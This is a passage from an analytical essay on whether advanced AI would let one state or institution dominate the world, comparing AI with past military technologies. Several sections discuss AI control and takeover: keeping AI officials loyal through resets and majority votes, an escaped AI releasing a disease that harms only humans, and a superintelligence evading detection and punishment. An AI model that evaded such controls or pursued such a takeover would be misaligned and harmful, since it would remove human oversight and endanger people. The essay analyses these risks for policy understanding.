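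Fearon expects AGI to favor defense on land once several states have it, because attackers still have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. The evidence from first-person-view drones in Ukraine supports him. But he thinks that if only one side could disable the other's communications while protecting its own, that side's conventional forces might be far more effective, at least for a while.

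A state that leads in AI but could not safely attack Russia or China might still conquer or intimidate many of the roughly 150 states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. This would produce a few large blocs, as Orwell predicted in 1945, rather than a single world power.

### Computing power and the siege train

Only a few companies and governments can afford the chips, power stations and data centers that the most advanced AI requires. The siege train likewise gave rich rulers an advantage over poor ones. If wars also came to depend on factories full of robots, military economies of scale would be even greater.

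However, the cost of a given AI ability falls quickly as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose a system costs $10 billion to train and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year (both figures are invented). After three years it would cost $370 million, and after five years about $41 million. A large power would then have an advantage only in the newest systems. That advantage would matter if the newest systems could defeat older ones, but might not if the older ones were good enough to deter an attack.

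Cheap AI could even give large powers a reason to take control. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay, starts from the fear that AI will let small groups make weapons that could kill almost everyone and that nobody can defend against. It predicts that the United States and China will nationalize their leading laboratories and then stop everyone else from building such AI, perhaps by taking over the whole supply chain. In this scenario, power consolidates because attack becomes too easy, leaving two powers working together.

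The Tokugawa shoguns' monopoly of gunmaking, which may have helped keep Japan at peace, is a partial precedent for controlling advanced AI. But the shoguns gained it only after they had united the country. To control AI jointly, the United States and China would need to cooperate closely while each still feared the other, and they would have to monitor software, which is easier to copy than a gun.

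A reply to the essay argues that spreading dangerous weapons protects ordinary people. In this account, rulers had to take peasants seriously once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight, and democracy followed. Quigley also linked cheap weapons to democracy. But a musket could not kill a million people, so the safety of a world full of muskets is little evidence that a world in which anyone could make a plague would be safe.

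The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* predicts fragmentation instead. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and hit bombers as far away as Siberia, and Israel attacked Iran's air defenses with drones launched from inside Iran. The essay argues that distance no longer protects a state's bases and power stations, so armed groups with similar drones could make weak states ungovernable. Warlords or companies might then take over, as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed much of what is now Canada. Richer states would survive by watching their own people closely.

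This forecast separates internal from external consolidation more carefully than Forethought's does. A government could use AI to gain almost complete control at home without being able to conquer anyone. However, both the essay's main examples are operations by capable states, and neither shows that a small group could do the same.

### Ruling with AI officials and soldiers

AI might be able to govern a distant city as well as destroy it, which nuclear missiles and long-range drones cannot do. In this respect it is more like Qin's combination of conscript army and county magistrate. Many earlier empires weakened because governors far from the capital kept the taxes and soldiers rebelled or changed sides. AI officials could report at once from anywhere, and an AI soldier would have no family or home province to put before its orders.

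Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, develops this argument furthest. It claims that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. It argues that a dominant institution with AGI could prevent each of the things that have made governments unstable in the past, such as foreign attack, the death of rulers, new technology and rebellion. A coup, for instance, needs soldiers who will join it or stand aside, and there would be none if aligned AI systems ran the army and the police.

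The death of rulers may matter less than expected. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was the main cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging.

The paper also proposes ways to keep the AI officials themselves loyal. The institution could regularly reset them to a tested state, or have several decide separately and follow the majority. If each independently has a 10% chance of making a bad decision, a majority of three goes wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of eleven only 0.03% of the time. But copies of one system might all share the same flaw, and then a vote would not help. Egypt's sultans bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because they expected them to be loyal, but the Mamluks seized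 power in 1250.

Its claims are about what would be possible, not what is likely, and they assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They support Forethought's fourth premise, that a leader could rule, but not the premise that a leader could gain that dominance. They also depend on alignment, which the paper says nobody yet knows how to achieve.

Better administration does not always favor larger states. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, if AI made distance from the capital a hundred times less important, the best size for a country would grow tenfold. If AI also made government a hundred times cheaper, the best size would be the same as without AI, because small countries could afford good government too. The best size in the model is the one that suits the people, and a ruler with an AI army might ignore it.

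Weisiger doubts that military superiority would lead to control. He argues that the United States had enough military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the kind of government it wanted. He expects people to resist even harder if they suspect that an AI wrote the messages telling them to obey. He is right that winning battles was not enough, but the United States also lacked loyal local officials and police, which AI might supply. These wars are therefore weaker evidence about a conqueror that could use AI for this work instead of persuading people to do it.

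### When growth favors the defender

AI may mostly give armies more of what they already use, such as drones and cyberattacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when attacker and defender increase their investment equally, in many cases the increase helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of an invasion divides a border into points. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. Only a limited number of soldiers can fight effectively at one point. The table assumes ten points, room for 10,000 soldiers per side at each, and an attacker that loses two soldiers for every defender it meets.

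| Soldiers on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0 |

When forces are small, the attacker can exploit thinly held stretches of the border, which disappear once forces are large enough. The unbroken trenches of the First World War fit this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They think that doubling both sides' resources in 1940 might have helped the defense.

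The same logic applies to flaws in software. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the attacker will on average know of 9 that the defender has not found and fixed. If each side finds 50, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls to 9, and if the defender finds all 100, the attacker has none left to exploit. AI that searches for flaws could therefore make cyberattacks easier for some years and then much harder. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that this happens only if defenders invest, and many organizations are slow to do so.

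Drone swarms might follow the same course if defenders could fill the air around a target with their own drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. Even if defenders eventually gained the advantage, attackers might hold it long enough beforehand for one power to win.

### Could many powers coexist?

Past technological revolutions give some reason to expect less dramatic changes from AI. Computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage through cyberattacks. The share of the world's people who die in war has varied widely since 1400 but shows no clear long-term trend, even though weapons have changed enormously. This may be because every attacker also has to defend itself. An invader must hold the territory it takes, and a hacker must protect its own computers, so a weapon that helps only attackers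 may help any one state less than it first appears to.

But deaths in war are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. They were very high in the First World War, when defense was strong, because neither side could win quickly. Even if the balance is stable in the long term, a temporary shift can destroy a state permanently. The Mamluk sultanate fell to the Ottomans, who had better guns, and did not recover when other states later caught up. An AI that had escaped human control might not need to defend itself against the weapons it used, since it could, for instance, release a disease that harmed only people.

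Several AI powers might coexist even if attack were easy, as long as they could detect and punish it. An attack makes sense only if:

chance of escaping detection × gain > chance of detection × punishment

If the gain is 100 and the punishment is 400, an attacker should hold back whenever the chance of detection is above 20%. Large attacks are harder to hide because they take many steps and involve many people, any of whom might talk. With a 5% chance of detection at each of ten steps, the overall chance is about 40%. States could raise this chance by monitoring each other's data centers.

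Superintelligence could undermine each part of this calculation. An AI might not need human helpers, who are often the ones who reveal a plot. It might invent a weapon that nobody was watching for, or build its forces underground or in space. Punishment would deter much less if the attacker could survive it. Detection and punishment are therefore more likely to keep the peace while states have roughly human-level AI than after one of them builds something far more capable, and the human-level period might be short.

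### Where the historical comparison fails

Past changes in weapons gave other states time to respond. Mounted archery took about 500 years to spread across the steppe, and nearly a century passed between the first effective siege guns and the mature bastioned fortress. If AI progress took months, governments might have to respond before they understood what had changed, and building submarines or negotiating treaties would still take years.

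Unlike a cannon, AI could also improve itself, and it could do so without a war and without revealing the improvements to rivals. In Hoffman's account of early modern Europe, rulers improved their guns by fighting and copying each other, so a lead seldom lasted. Self-improvement is the best reason to think that a lead in AI might grow when earlier leads shrank. The history of weapons offers less evidence on this than on any other part of Forethought's argument.

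The skeptics draw on history more than those who expect one power to win do, but mostly on recent wars between established states. Fearon relies on the nuclear age, and Weisiger on cases from 1940 to Ukraine. Garfinkel and Dafoe, writing for a general audience in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), note that forecasts of changes in the balance between offense and defense have often failed, including before 1914. They think it is easier to predict the effects of having more of an existing weapon than the effects of an entirely new one.
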